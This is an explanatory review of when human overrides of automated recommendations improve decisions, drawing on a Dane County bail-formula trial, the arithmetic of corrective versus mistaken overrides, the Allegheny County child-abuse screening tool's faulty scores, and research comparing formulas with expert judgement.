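# When human override of automated recommendations improves outcomes, and the role of prior experience in deciding without them

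## What an override is and when it can improve a decision

A human override is a final decision that departs from an automated system's recommendation. Overrides can occur wherever software advises and a member of staff decides, as in some courts, hospitals, schools, retailers and child-protection agencies. Organisations usually keep a person in charge to catch the software's mistakes. People also add mistakes of their own, and researchers disagree about whether and when they correct more than they add. Some would let staff override as they see fit, some would restrict overrides, and others would allow them only where an organisation has shown that they help. A narrower dispute is whether people override more accurately if they learned to make the decision before the system arrived.

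### A bail hearing

At a first court hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment there. The assessment is a formula that uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal record to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime, and committing a violent one. A second formula combines those scores with local policy to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received this recommendation before hearing the case and deciding.

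The judge saw the formula's recommendation in 948 cases and overrode it in 232, about 24%. In 162 of those overrides, the formula had recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. In another 943 cases, the judge decided without seeing the recommendation, and the decision differed from it 30% of the time. These differences were not overrides, because the judge didn't know what the formula had recommended, but they provide a baseline. Compared with that baseline, seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by only about 5.6 percentage points.

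The same terms apply in other settings. The *system* is the software that produces the score or recommendation, whether it is a nine-item formula or a large AI model. *Discretion* is the authority to override, and a *corrective override* is an override of a wrong recommendation. *Unassisted experience* is practice in making the same decision without the system's recommendation. A judge who handled bail for years before the county adopted the assessment has this experience. That judge's skill may fade for lack of practice once the system does part of the work (*deskilling*), and a judge who starts later may never acquire it (*never-skilling*).

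Establishing that a recommendation was wrong is difficult. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as an error if the person would have stayed out of trouble without it, but nobody can observe what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation let them estimate how the judge's error rate changed with the recommendation, and put bounds on how the formula alone would have compared. A sound prediction can also lead to an unsuitable recommendation, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff at the child-abuse hotline they studied had to weigh more than the risk that the system scored.

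### Two opposite errors

People with discretion to override recommendations can do so too rarely or too often. Automation bias is following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it partly to mental shortcuts and partly to people's belief that the system's judgement is better than their own. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. When people make errors of omission, they in effect treat the absence of an alarm as a recommendation to do nothing.

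Wrong recommendations can greatly reduce the accuracy of the people reviewing them. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to about 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had first shown each reader ten correct suggestions in a row to build trust in the product, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures are not rates for everyday practice.

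Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one of its five studies, participants played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay over ten further rounds. Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in a model faster than in a person after the same mistake.

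Which of the two errors is more common may depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that much of the research on automation bias comes from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth at the time. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do. Every forecaster is sometimes wrong about that, so users see the system fail.

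Both terms describe how willing someone is to follow the system, but a person may be willing to reject bad recommendations and still be unable to identify them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally splits the loss from poor use of advice into a part due to following it too often or too rarely and a part due to failing to recognize when to follow it. This distinction matters for Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), requires providers to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may make overseers more willing to object, but they also need to be able to identify bad recommendations.

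### Better than what?

Three comparisons are easy to confuse. The first is between a person using the system and the same person working alone. The second is between a person using the system and the system alone, with every recommendation carried out. The third is between letting staff override freely and limiting their overrides, for instance to certain types of case.

Most experiments compare people using the system only with people working alone. That comparison helps an organisation decide whether to acquire the system, but it is of little use in deciding whether to allow overrides, because the whole gain may come from the recommendations that people accepted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average.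 Only 171 of the effects, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI working alone. In that subset, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier review by the same researchers, found the same pattern in mostly older, non-generative systems.

On average, the experiments did not find *complementarity*, which means that a person and a system together do better than either does alone. This is a stricter standard than overrides have to meet, since overriding a weak system can improve on its decisions and still leave the pair doing worse than an expert working alone. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages do not predict how any particular workplace will fare.

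In Dane County the usual pattern was reversed. The judge made wrong decisions at the same rate with the formula's recommendation as without it. But the formula alone would have done worse than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, chiefly because it recommended cash bail for people who did not need it. A county that automated the decision because of the formula's predictive record would have made it less accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, makes the general point that a tool that predicts well may still not outperform judges, and one that does outperform them may not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

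### The arithmetic of overriding

For a yes-or-no decision, three quantities settle whether overrides make the final decisions more accurate than the recommendations:

- *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong
- *h*, the share of wrong recommendations that people override
- *f*, the share of right recommendations that people override

If staff carry out every recommendation, the share of correct decisions is 1 − *e*. If they may override, correct decisions come from two places: right recommendations that they leave alone, which make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) of all cases, and wrong recommendations that they override, which make up *eh*. With only two options, departing from a wrong answer always produces the right one. Subtracting 1 − *e* from the sum of the two gives

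net gain in accuracy = *eh* − (1 − *e*)*f*

If a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, staff who override half of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones correct 50 errors and make 45 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%. If a better system is wrong in only 20 of 1,000 cases and staff override at the same rates, they correct 10 errors and make 49 new ones, and accuracy falls from 98% to 94.1%.

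| Recommendations wrong (*e*) | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Errors made per 1,000 cases | Net change | Highest *f* at which overriding breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | +60 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | +5 | 5.6% |
| 4% | 20 | 48 | −28 | 2.1% |
| 2% | 10 | 49 | −39 | 1.0% |

*In every row h = 50% and f = 5%, except that the last column shows how high f could go with h still at 50%.*

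Overrides produce a net gain when *h*/*f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is the same as saying that more than half of them are corrective. When the system errs in 10% of cases, staff must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. When it errs in 2%, they must be more than 49 times as likely. The staff in the example meet the test with the weaker system, where 50 of their 95 overrides are corrective, but fall far short with the stronger one, where only 10 of 59 are. Their judgement is no worse in the second case, but there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

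Such a loss is easy to miss in a trial that only compares staff using the system with staff working alone. If the same staff would have decided 850 of the 1,000 cases correctly on their own, reaching 941 with the better system looks like a large success, even though following every recommendation would have produced 980 correct decisions.

The example holds *h* and *f* fixed, but real people adjust, and apparently not in the way the condition requires. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for targets with the help of boxes drawn by a mock model. As the researchers made the model more accurate, participants became more likely to accept a box around the wrong item, so *h* fell. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites earlier research on diagnostic automation which found that people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable,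 but by less than the improvement warrants, which keeps *f* too high. If both tendencies operate together, a better system makes people less alert to its errors, while they still reject too much of its good advice.

Data in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough estimate of all three quantities. The paper pools ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on questions such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous, a video is a deepfake, or an offender will be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases it was right and contradicted the person's own judgement, and people adopted its answer in only 34% of those cases. In 13% of cases it was wrong and contradicted them, and they rejected its answer in 80% of those cases.

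In every 1,000 cases, this means people correctly overrode about 104 of the 230 wrong recommendations and mistakenly overrode about 139 of the 770 right ones. (The calculation assumes, as Berger and colleagues do in their model, that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.) So *h* is about 45%, *f* is about 18%, and overriding led to about 35 fewer correct decisions than always following the AI. The advice still helped, raising the number of correct decisions from roughly 690 to roughly 735, compared with 770 for the AI alone. These are rounded averages over dissimilar tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI.

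Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to difficulty telling good advice from bad and partly to a general reluctance to take any. The remedy depends on which matters more. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have gained a great deal just by accepting more advice. When the person and the system are about equally accurate, accepting more or less advice achieves little because it moves *h* and *f* up or down together. Only getting better at telling good advice from bad will widen the gap between them.

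People can also notice an error without overriding it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they rarely revised their own ratings. Acting on every disagreement would have improved on the AI's ratings only if more than about 19% of them were wrong.

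An override rate alone can't show this, because it combines corrective and mistaken overrides. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported how often people accepted wrong advice, from which *h* can be calculated, but only eight reported how often people rejected right advice, which is *f*. Without *f*, people who override often look better at judging advice than they are, because their mistaken overrides aren't counted.

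The formula also shows why allowing overrides only in some cases can work better than allowing them in all cases or none. Suppose the system that is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000 makes 70 of those errors in 200 unusual cases that the organisation can identify in advance. Staff correct 40 of the 70 errors and spoil 6 of the 130 right recommendations. In the 800 routine cases, they correct 10 errors and introduce 39. Allowing overrides everywhere gives a net gain of five correct decisions, as before, while allowing them only in the unusual cases gives a gain of 34. These numbers are invented, but in general a small overall gain can hide one group of cases in which overriding works well and another in which it does damage.

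### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but most organisations consider some mistakes worse than others. Let *B* be the harm that a corrective override prevents and *C* the harm that a mistaken override causes. Overriding then reduces expected harm if *ehB* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fC*, so *h*/*f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e* multiplied by *C*/*B*.

In a hypothetical clinic, a system recommends for or against a follow-up test, and a missed illness does ten times as much harm as a needless test. Among 1,000 recommendations against testing, 2% of them wrong, doctors with the same *h* and *f* as before catch 10 illnesses and order 49 needless tests. Their overrides lower accuracy but reduce total harm, because they prevent harm equal to 100 needless tests and cause harm equal to 49. Among 1,000 recommendations in favour of testing, again 2% of them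 wrong, the same behaviour avoids 10 needless tests but misses 49 illnesses, which does as much harm as 490 needless tests. Letting doctors add a test is therefore a different policy from letting them cancel one, and an organisation needs separate figures for each.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single case. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes this threshold from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. A checker should compare how likely the evidence is to appear if the item is wrong with how likely it is to appear if the item is right, and intervene when the ratio is high enough. The ratio required depends on the odds that the item is right and on how good or bad each outcome would be. With equal stakes, it is again (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 9 for a system that errs in 10% of cases and 49 for one that errs in 2%. The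 paper applies this to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. If a test gives credit only for errors caught, people can score better by being more suspicious, so the paper recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the false ones.

### The broken leg

Some evidence is strong enough to clear a threshold of 49. In the standard example, from a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Suppose the formula puts the chance at 90%, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. That person should drop the prediction, even without statistics on how often people with broken legs go to the cinema. In the same book, as Dietvorst and colleagues recount, Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that formulas outperformed human forecasters.

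The override is justified in this case because a broken leg is missing from the formula, easy to verify and nearly decisive. It is too rare for the formula to include, so the prediction doesn't account for it. To offset the prediction, a broken leg needs to be only nine times as common on evenings when the professor stays at home as on evenings when he goes out, and the actual ratio must be far higher. A cold or a bad mood might also keep him in, but the ratio for either is unlikely to reach nine to one.

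A fact of this sort is *private information*, meaning something relevant that the person can see and the system cannot. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish it from noise, which consists of vivid cues that carry little or no information. A gang tattoo or an expression of remorse might tell a judge something that the recorded data leave out. A defendant's demeanour, or the judge's own fatigue, can sway the decision just as strongly while predicting almost nothing. The two may feel alike to the judge, but they have opposite effects on accuracy. Overrides based on pure noise reverse right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so *h* equals *f* and accuracy falls whenever the system is right more than half the time. If a system errs in 10% of cases, overriding 5% of its recommendations at random corrects 5 errors per 1,000 recommendations and introduces 45.

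But not every useful override depends on a rare, decisive fact. The Dane County judge departed from about a quarter of the recommendations, far too many for each to have involved a broken-leg fact. Yet the judge made fewer errors in predicting missed court dates and violent crime than the formula would have made alone. When a system is wrong often enough, the threshold for a useful override is low, and ordinary judgement about ordinary facts can meet it.

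## The case for letting people override: a child-abuse hotline whose scores were wrong

Supporters of broad discretion argue that nobody knows in advance when a system will fail. A software fault, for instance, can raise the share of wrong recommendations without anyone noticing. Staff who still make up their own minds may stop some of these, whereas staff told to follow the system will carry them out. The strongest field evidence for this argument comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. For more than two years, some of the risk scores its staff saw were wrong.

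### The hotline and its score

When someone calls the hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate the family. The law requires an investigation of some reports, including those of bodily injury and sexual abuse. The screener may close the others, which mostly concern possible neglect, without an investigation. Screeners have the caller's account and can search county records on everyone involved, including earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history.

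Until August 2016, screeners and their supervisors searched those records by hand and had no standard way to weigh what they found. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page, an analysis of that period found staff closed 27% of the highest-risk cases without investigation and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to make better use of the records.

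The first version combined two statistical models, one estimating the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years and the other the chance that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of the cases. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the household. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a report by the tool's developers, give the example of an older child who scores 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, and a younger one who scores 7 and 11. The screener would see 15. The American Civil Liberties Union, in *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, counts hiding the children's individual scores as one of the policy choices built into the tool.

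If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool also flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. Despite the name, supervisors often gave it. Only this flag was strictly a recommendation. Without it, the decision belonged to the screener, so investigating a family with a score of 5 was an override only in the looser sense that it departed from what the score implied.

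The score played no part in what happened after screening. A different social worker carried out the investigation. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) states in a review of research on the tool that neither investigators nor caseworkers ever see the score.

### The fault

The tool queried the county's databases for its inputs while the screener worked on the report. Some queries wrongly returned zero, as if the family had no history of the kind the query looked for, and the model calculated a score from these false zeros. The records themselves were intact, so a screener who opened them could read the correct entries.

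De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the proper data and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Some mismatches arose because the record of who was involved had changed as a case developed, for instance when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator, but the researchers expected such changes to matter less than the fault. Most of the wrong scores were close to the corrected ones.

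The county confirmed to the Associated Press that the fault had lasted more than two years and that it had since fixed it (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022). Researchers could not ethically have run such a test, because they would have had to give child-protection staff false information about real families. The fault therefore offered a rare chance to see how trained staff treat wrong scores when making real decisions.

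### What screeners did with the wrong scores

The first analysis, published in 2020, covers the tool's first 17 months. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded reports that had no score, that the county had to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports on which a screener had seen a score and had a choice.

Screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle, but they chose different ones. Among reports that the corrected score would have flagged, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp jump in the month of the launch.

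Screeners also didn't simply follow the displayed score. Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If they had gone by the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been the same. When a report should have carried a flag, screeners were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate as when the flag appeared.

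Screeners were worse at discounting scores that were too high. Inflated scores made little difference to the rate of investigation except in the highest band, where screeners investigated reports with inflated scores less often than those with accurate ones. Staff chose not to investigate 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of those flagged by mistake, and each of these overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

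The investigations that followed support the screeners' choices. After an investigation, the social worker decides whether to open a case and provide services to the family, which the county calls accepting it for service. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of those whose score was too low, against 15% of the others. The social workers had not seen the scores, and the gap was this large even though screeners had sent many more of the first group to be investigated.

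De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the tool's wrong scores did less damage because staff were free to override them. They argued that such faults are always possible, so organisations should design systems that help people find and correct mistakes. They recommended this over the full automation that some other researchers favour.

### The 2022 reanalysis

In 2022, De-Arteaga and the same two colleagues studied the hotline again with a larger sample and a more careful method. They analysed 23,626 reports, 12,680 from before the tool's launch and 10,946 from after it. Screeners investigated 63% of the earlier group and 57% of the later one. Both rates are well above the 45% in the 2020 paper, so figures from the two studies cannot be combined.

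The new paper includes a breakdown of the 10,946 later reports that reveals how common wrong scores were. The displayed score matched the corrected one in only 22% of reports. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, though the researchers put errors of more than five points at just 10% of cases. The fault had a large effect on the flags:

| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flag warranted by the corrected score | 891 | 1,958 |
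| Flag not warranted | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool failed to flag more than two-thirds of the reports that it should have flagged. Screeners still investigated 77% of the reports that warranted a flag, and the rate was about the same whether or not the flag appeared. They investigated roughly 1,500 high-risk reports that the tool had failed to flag, all of which a county that investigated only flagged reports would have missed. Some of the credit belongs to the tool, since many of these reports still showed a fairly high score, and a county that automated its decisions with a lower cut-off would have caught some of them.

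The researchers then used a regression to compare reports with the same corrected score, adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was accurate (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 1.9). An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of investigation to 63%. Once investigated, reports with scores that were too low had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or to the reopening of an old case. A displayed score that was too high raised the odds of an investigation by a factor of only about 1.2, and the investigations were no less likely to lead to services.

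The results were less reassuring for reports that were wrongly flagged. Their odds of being investigated were about 2.4 times those of similar reports without a flag, and the investigations appeared less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The flag, or the trouble of getting a supervisor's approval, may have pushed staff into needless investigations. There were only 41 wrongly flagged reports, and neither estimate met the researchers' 1% standard for statistical significance. The researchers describe the result as a hint of automation bias.

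The 2020 paper, which seemed to show staff handling wrong flags well, compared wrongly flagged reports with all flagged reports. The reanalysis compared them with similar reports that had no flag. Staff can override wrong flags more readily than correct ones and still be influenced by the wrong ones.

There is therefore a great deal of evidence that staff added investigations when the score was too low, but very little that they were good at cancelling investigations when the flag was wrong. Wrong flags can explain only a small part of the cancelling, since there were just 41 of them. If staff investigated about 77% of the 891 correctly flagged reports, they closed around 200 without investigating. Some of those 200 decisions may have been right for reasons that the tool could not take into account, but the fault provides no evidence on whether they were.

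### Did screeners detect the errors?

Screeners could have made these seemingly corrective decisions without noticing that any score was wrong. For example, a screener who never looks at the score might investigate 60% of families with long records and 30% of families with short ones. If a fault hides part of some long records from the model, those families might get a score of 13, the same as families with short records whose 13 is accurate. Among reports scored 13, the screener would then investigate the families with long records twice as often, just by reading the records as usual.

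Several findings fit this account. Before the tool existed, screeners were already more likely to investigate reports that it would have scored highly. In the 2022 sample, the correlation between the corrected score and the rate of investigation was 0.90 before the launch and 0.98 after it. The fault also lasted more than two years, and De-Arteaga and colleagues write that screeners might have noticed it if the tool had displayed its inputs. This suggests that screeners did not realise the tool was broken, though they may well have found some individual scores odd.

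*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) studied similar scores using verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and took notice only of very high or very low ones. They explained away disagreements with the algorithm by pointing to its reliance on historical data and lack of context, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. If Allegheny's screeners behaved the same way, they would have given little weight to scores of 11 to 15, the band with the most striking contrast in the 2020 paper, whether those scores were right or wrong.

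Earlier research at the hotline, as summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, found that screeners' decisions followed their own ratings of risk and safety more closely than the tool's score. In later interviews, screeners said they used the details of an allegation to work out what had happened in a family, then relied on or overruled the score accordingly. Still, investigations of the highest-scoring reports rose sharply when the tool was introduced, so screeners did not disregard it entirely. They seem to have paid attention to very high scores and otherwise relied mainly on the call and the records.

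In the regression, screeners investigated reports with wrongly low scores more often than other reports with the same corrected score. If they had only been correcting the score in their heads, they would have treated both groups alike, so the reports with wrongly low scores must have looked worse in some way that even the corrected score missed. This is probably because the errors were not random. A query that wrongly returns zero can only change an entry that was not already zero, so families with more on record were more likely to have wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues confirmed that they could partly predict the size of the error from the features of the case.

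Neither the researchers nor the county could reproduce the fault, however, which rules out the most useful check. The researchers would have calculated the wrong scores that the tool would have shown for reports from 2015, when screeners had no scores, and seen whether screeners already investigated such families at the same high rate. An equal rate would have meant that screeners were just carrying on as before once they had the tool.

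For a county deciding whether to allow discretion, it may not matter whether staff knew that a score was wrong, because a second reading of the evidence protects families from a broken data feed either way. But this fault was unusually easy to offset, because screeners already consulted a database that held the correct information. Errors are harder to recognise when the system has read the right data and still predicts the wrong outcome, and the hotline's experience provides little evidence that people can recognise such errors.

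### How good is the yardstick?

Both papers judge screeners partly by how closely their decisions matched the corrected score, but that score is only a prediction, so a screener who departed from it was not necessarily wrong. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that when only one of two children was later removed from home, the second version of the tool gave that child the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had reported 77% to 78% for the first version, but later found this was too high because siblings could appear in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it.

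The developers' changes suggest that some of the disagreements were reasonable. Screeners had long relied heavily on the nature of the allegation, which the first version left out, and the developers added it to the second. They also dropped the model that predicted new reports, partly because repeated calls about a custody dispute could produce a high score without any serious abuse. Screeners had found that model's high scores less convincing as grounds for an investigation.

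Removal from home is a decision by the authorities, so a model that predicts it may predict how the child-protection system will respond, rather than whether a child will come to harm. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they linked the scores to hospital records to check. Children in the high-risk group had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for an injury and 1.46 times the odds of one for an abusive injury. The scores were therefore associated with harm, though less strongly for Black children than for others.

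Acceptance for service has a similar weakness, because it is also a decision by the agency's staff. The investigating social worker never sees the score, so it cannot have influenced that decision directly. But investigators may take the same family history as seriously as screeners do, and their agreement would then partly reflect a shared outlook. Opening a case also does not prove that a child was in danger or that the services helped.

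The measure also covers only families that the county investigated, so it misses reports that screeners wrongly closed. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office*, tried to assess both kinds of decision. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By that standard, introducing the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but "may have slightly decreased accuracy" among closed reports, according to the passage quoted in MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*. Repeat reports are also a rough measure, because harm can go unreported and a repeated complaint can be unfounded.

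In the 2022 data, the share of investigations that led to services or a reopened case rose from 25% before the tool to 33% after it, which suggests a similar improvement in choosing which families to investigate. But this compares staff with the tool to staff without it, and neither paper estimates how accurate the county's decisions would have been if it had followed every score. Randomised trials in child protection come closer to isolating the effect of such scores.

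### Racial and income gaps

The reanalysis does compare the screeners with the tool alone on one measure, the racial gap in investigation rates. After the launch, staff investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others, a gap of nine percentage points. Before the launch, the rates were 68% and 59%, also a nine-point gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated the same number of reports but picked those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

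The difference by neighbourhood was larger still. Staff investigated 58% of reports from neighbourhoods where at least a fifth of households were poor and 57% of reports from other neighbourhoods. If they had followed the tool alone, they would have investigated 65% and 54%.

The gaps were smaller because the score was only one of the things screeners considered, and the others were distributed more evenly across groups. The regression found no clear difference by race or neighbourhood poverty in how screeners responded to the score.

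Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found the same tendency over a longer period. They studied four years of decisions and concluded that screeners had reduced the gap between Black and white children compared with the algorithm alone. According to the Associated Press, the university's researchers calculated that the tool would have flagged 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect between August 2016 and May 2018, against 20.8% of white children. They also found that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. Erin Dalton, the head of the county's human services department, called the comparison "hypothetical" and far removed from how the county used the tool.

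A smaller gap is a benefit of discretion if the tool's extra investigations of Black families would have been unjustified. The comparison cannot show whether they would have been, because it counts investigations without determining which families needed one. It also uses the scores the tool displayed, so the 15-point gap reflects the faulty tool and might have been different without the fault.

Researchers also disagree about whether the tool changed the gap that existed before it was introduced. The reanalysis found no effect, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services emphasises a 2023 study, two of whose three authors helped to develop the tool. That study estimated that the tool had cut the difference in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. If that estimate is right, screeners treated those families more evenly with the tool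 than without it. This would still be compatible with the finding that the tool alone would have done worse than staff using it.

### Records, time and earlier training

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why screeners coped so well with the wrong scores, because every screener worked under much the same conditions. They suggested several features of the hotline that might have helped, based on their analysis and conversations with county staff.

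The main explanation was that screeners could still consult the call and the full records. When a faulty query left a family's earlier cases out of the model's data, the screener could still see them. The researchers also mention time, since access would have been of little use without time to look. The explanation is plausible because it identifies how correct information could have reached the decision. It also suggests that the result would not carry over to a workplace where staff see little besides a score or must decide in seconds.

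The tool also showed only a score, with no reasons, and the researchers were unsure whether this helped or hurt. If it had listed its inputs, a screener might have noticed that the entries were wrong and reported the fault. But screeners might also have trusted a tidy list and been less likely to open the original records, and the false zeros would then have misled them more.

The last suggestion is that experience without the tool helped. The screeners had learned to make these decisions before it arrived, so they had practice reading the raw records and working out what they meant. This is the origin of the idea that overrides work better among people who once did the job without the system.

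The researchers asked whether the earlier experience had played an important role, and whether screeners who started after the launch would behave the same way. They added that an answer could inform decisions about training new staff to use other sources of information, so that they don't rely too heavily on the score. In 2022 De-Arteaga and colleagues asked the question again in nearly the same words, but said that "many" of the screeners had the earlier training, a qualification missing from the first paper.

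Neither paper shows whether prior experience of deciding without the tool helped screeners override wrong scores, because neither reports a comparison between screeners who had that experience and screeners who lacked it. The closest evidence is a supplementary analysis of seven screeners who had each handled at least 500 reports before the launch and at least 500 after it. Three of them had apparently already been relying on much the same information as the tool, and their response to the level of risk changed little after the launch. The other four responded more strongly to risk afterwards. This suggests that experienced screeners differed from one another, but all seven had worked without the tool, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of experience from that of the records they could all read. Researchers have since compared senior and junior screeners to test the idea more directly.

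Even a difference between long-serving and new staff would need careful interpretation, because people who stay in a demanding job for years may be better at it than those who leave, and they have had more practice of every kind, including with the tool.

### What became of the tool

The county replaced the first version in late 2018 and changed its rules on overriding. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that the new rules covered low scores as well as high ones. If a household scored above 17 and included a child aged 16 or under, the software selected an investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagreed had to explain why in writing. About 24% of reports fell into this group. For another 4%, with scores below 11 and no child under 12, the software recommended closing the report. Screeners kept full discretion over the remaining 72%.

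By April 2024 the county had widened the low-risk rule to scores of up to 12 in households where every child was at least seven, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. When either the low-risk or the high-risk rule applies, the screener sees a label such as "high-risk protocol" instead of the number. Supervisors can reverse both defaults and regularly do. The low-risk default deserves particular scrutiny because the false zeros in the earlier fault mostly pushed scores down. If that happened again, the rule could close some families' reports unless a supervisor stepped in.

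The Associated Press (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was examining the tool over concerns that it could lead to discrimination against families with disabilities. The county still uses it and says on its current web page that staff use the score alongside their own experience and clinical expertise.

In the 2024 review, the county took the episode with the wrong scores as a sign that its staff found the tool helpful but didn't rely on it too much. It also planned to teach new screeners how the tool works, and to give all screeners feedback on which kinds of override tend to improve decisions and which make them worse.

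## The case for restricting overrides: people often make good recommendations worse

At the Allegheny hotline, staff discretion limited the damage from a broken system. Supporters of restriction are more concerned with systems that work. They argue that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, and that experts who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions to it. In the arithmetic of overriding, they think *e* is low and *f* is too high. An organisation can restrict overrides without fully automating decisions by capping their number, requiring a second signature for each, or limiting them to certain kinds of case.

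### Formulas against experts

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, gave this view early support. In this literature, "clinical" prediction means that an expert weighs the information mentally, and "statistical" or "actuarial" prediction means that a formula combines it. By 1989, when Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, researchers had made nearly 100 comparisons, and formulas had equalled or beaten the experts in almost all of them.

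Dawes, Faust and Meehl also concluded that experts who see the formula's conclusion and may change it find too many exceptions when left to themselves, so their changes make it worse more often than they improve it. They thought experts who overrode more sparingly might outperform the formula, but said nobody had studied this properly.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. One common explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while an expert's answer can shift with fatigue or the memory of a recent case.

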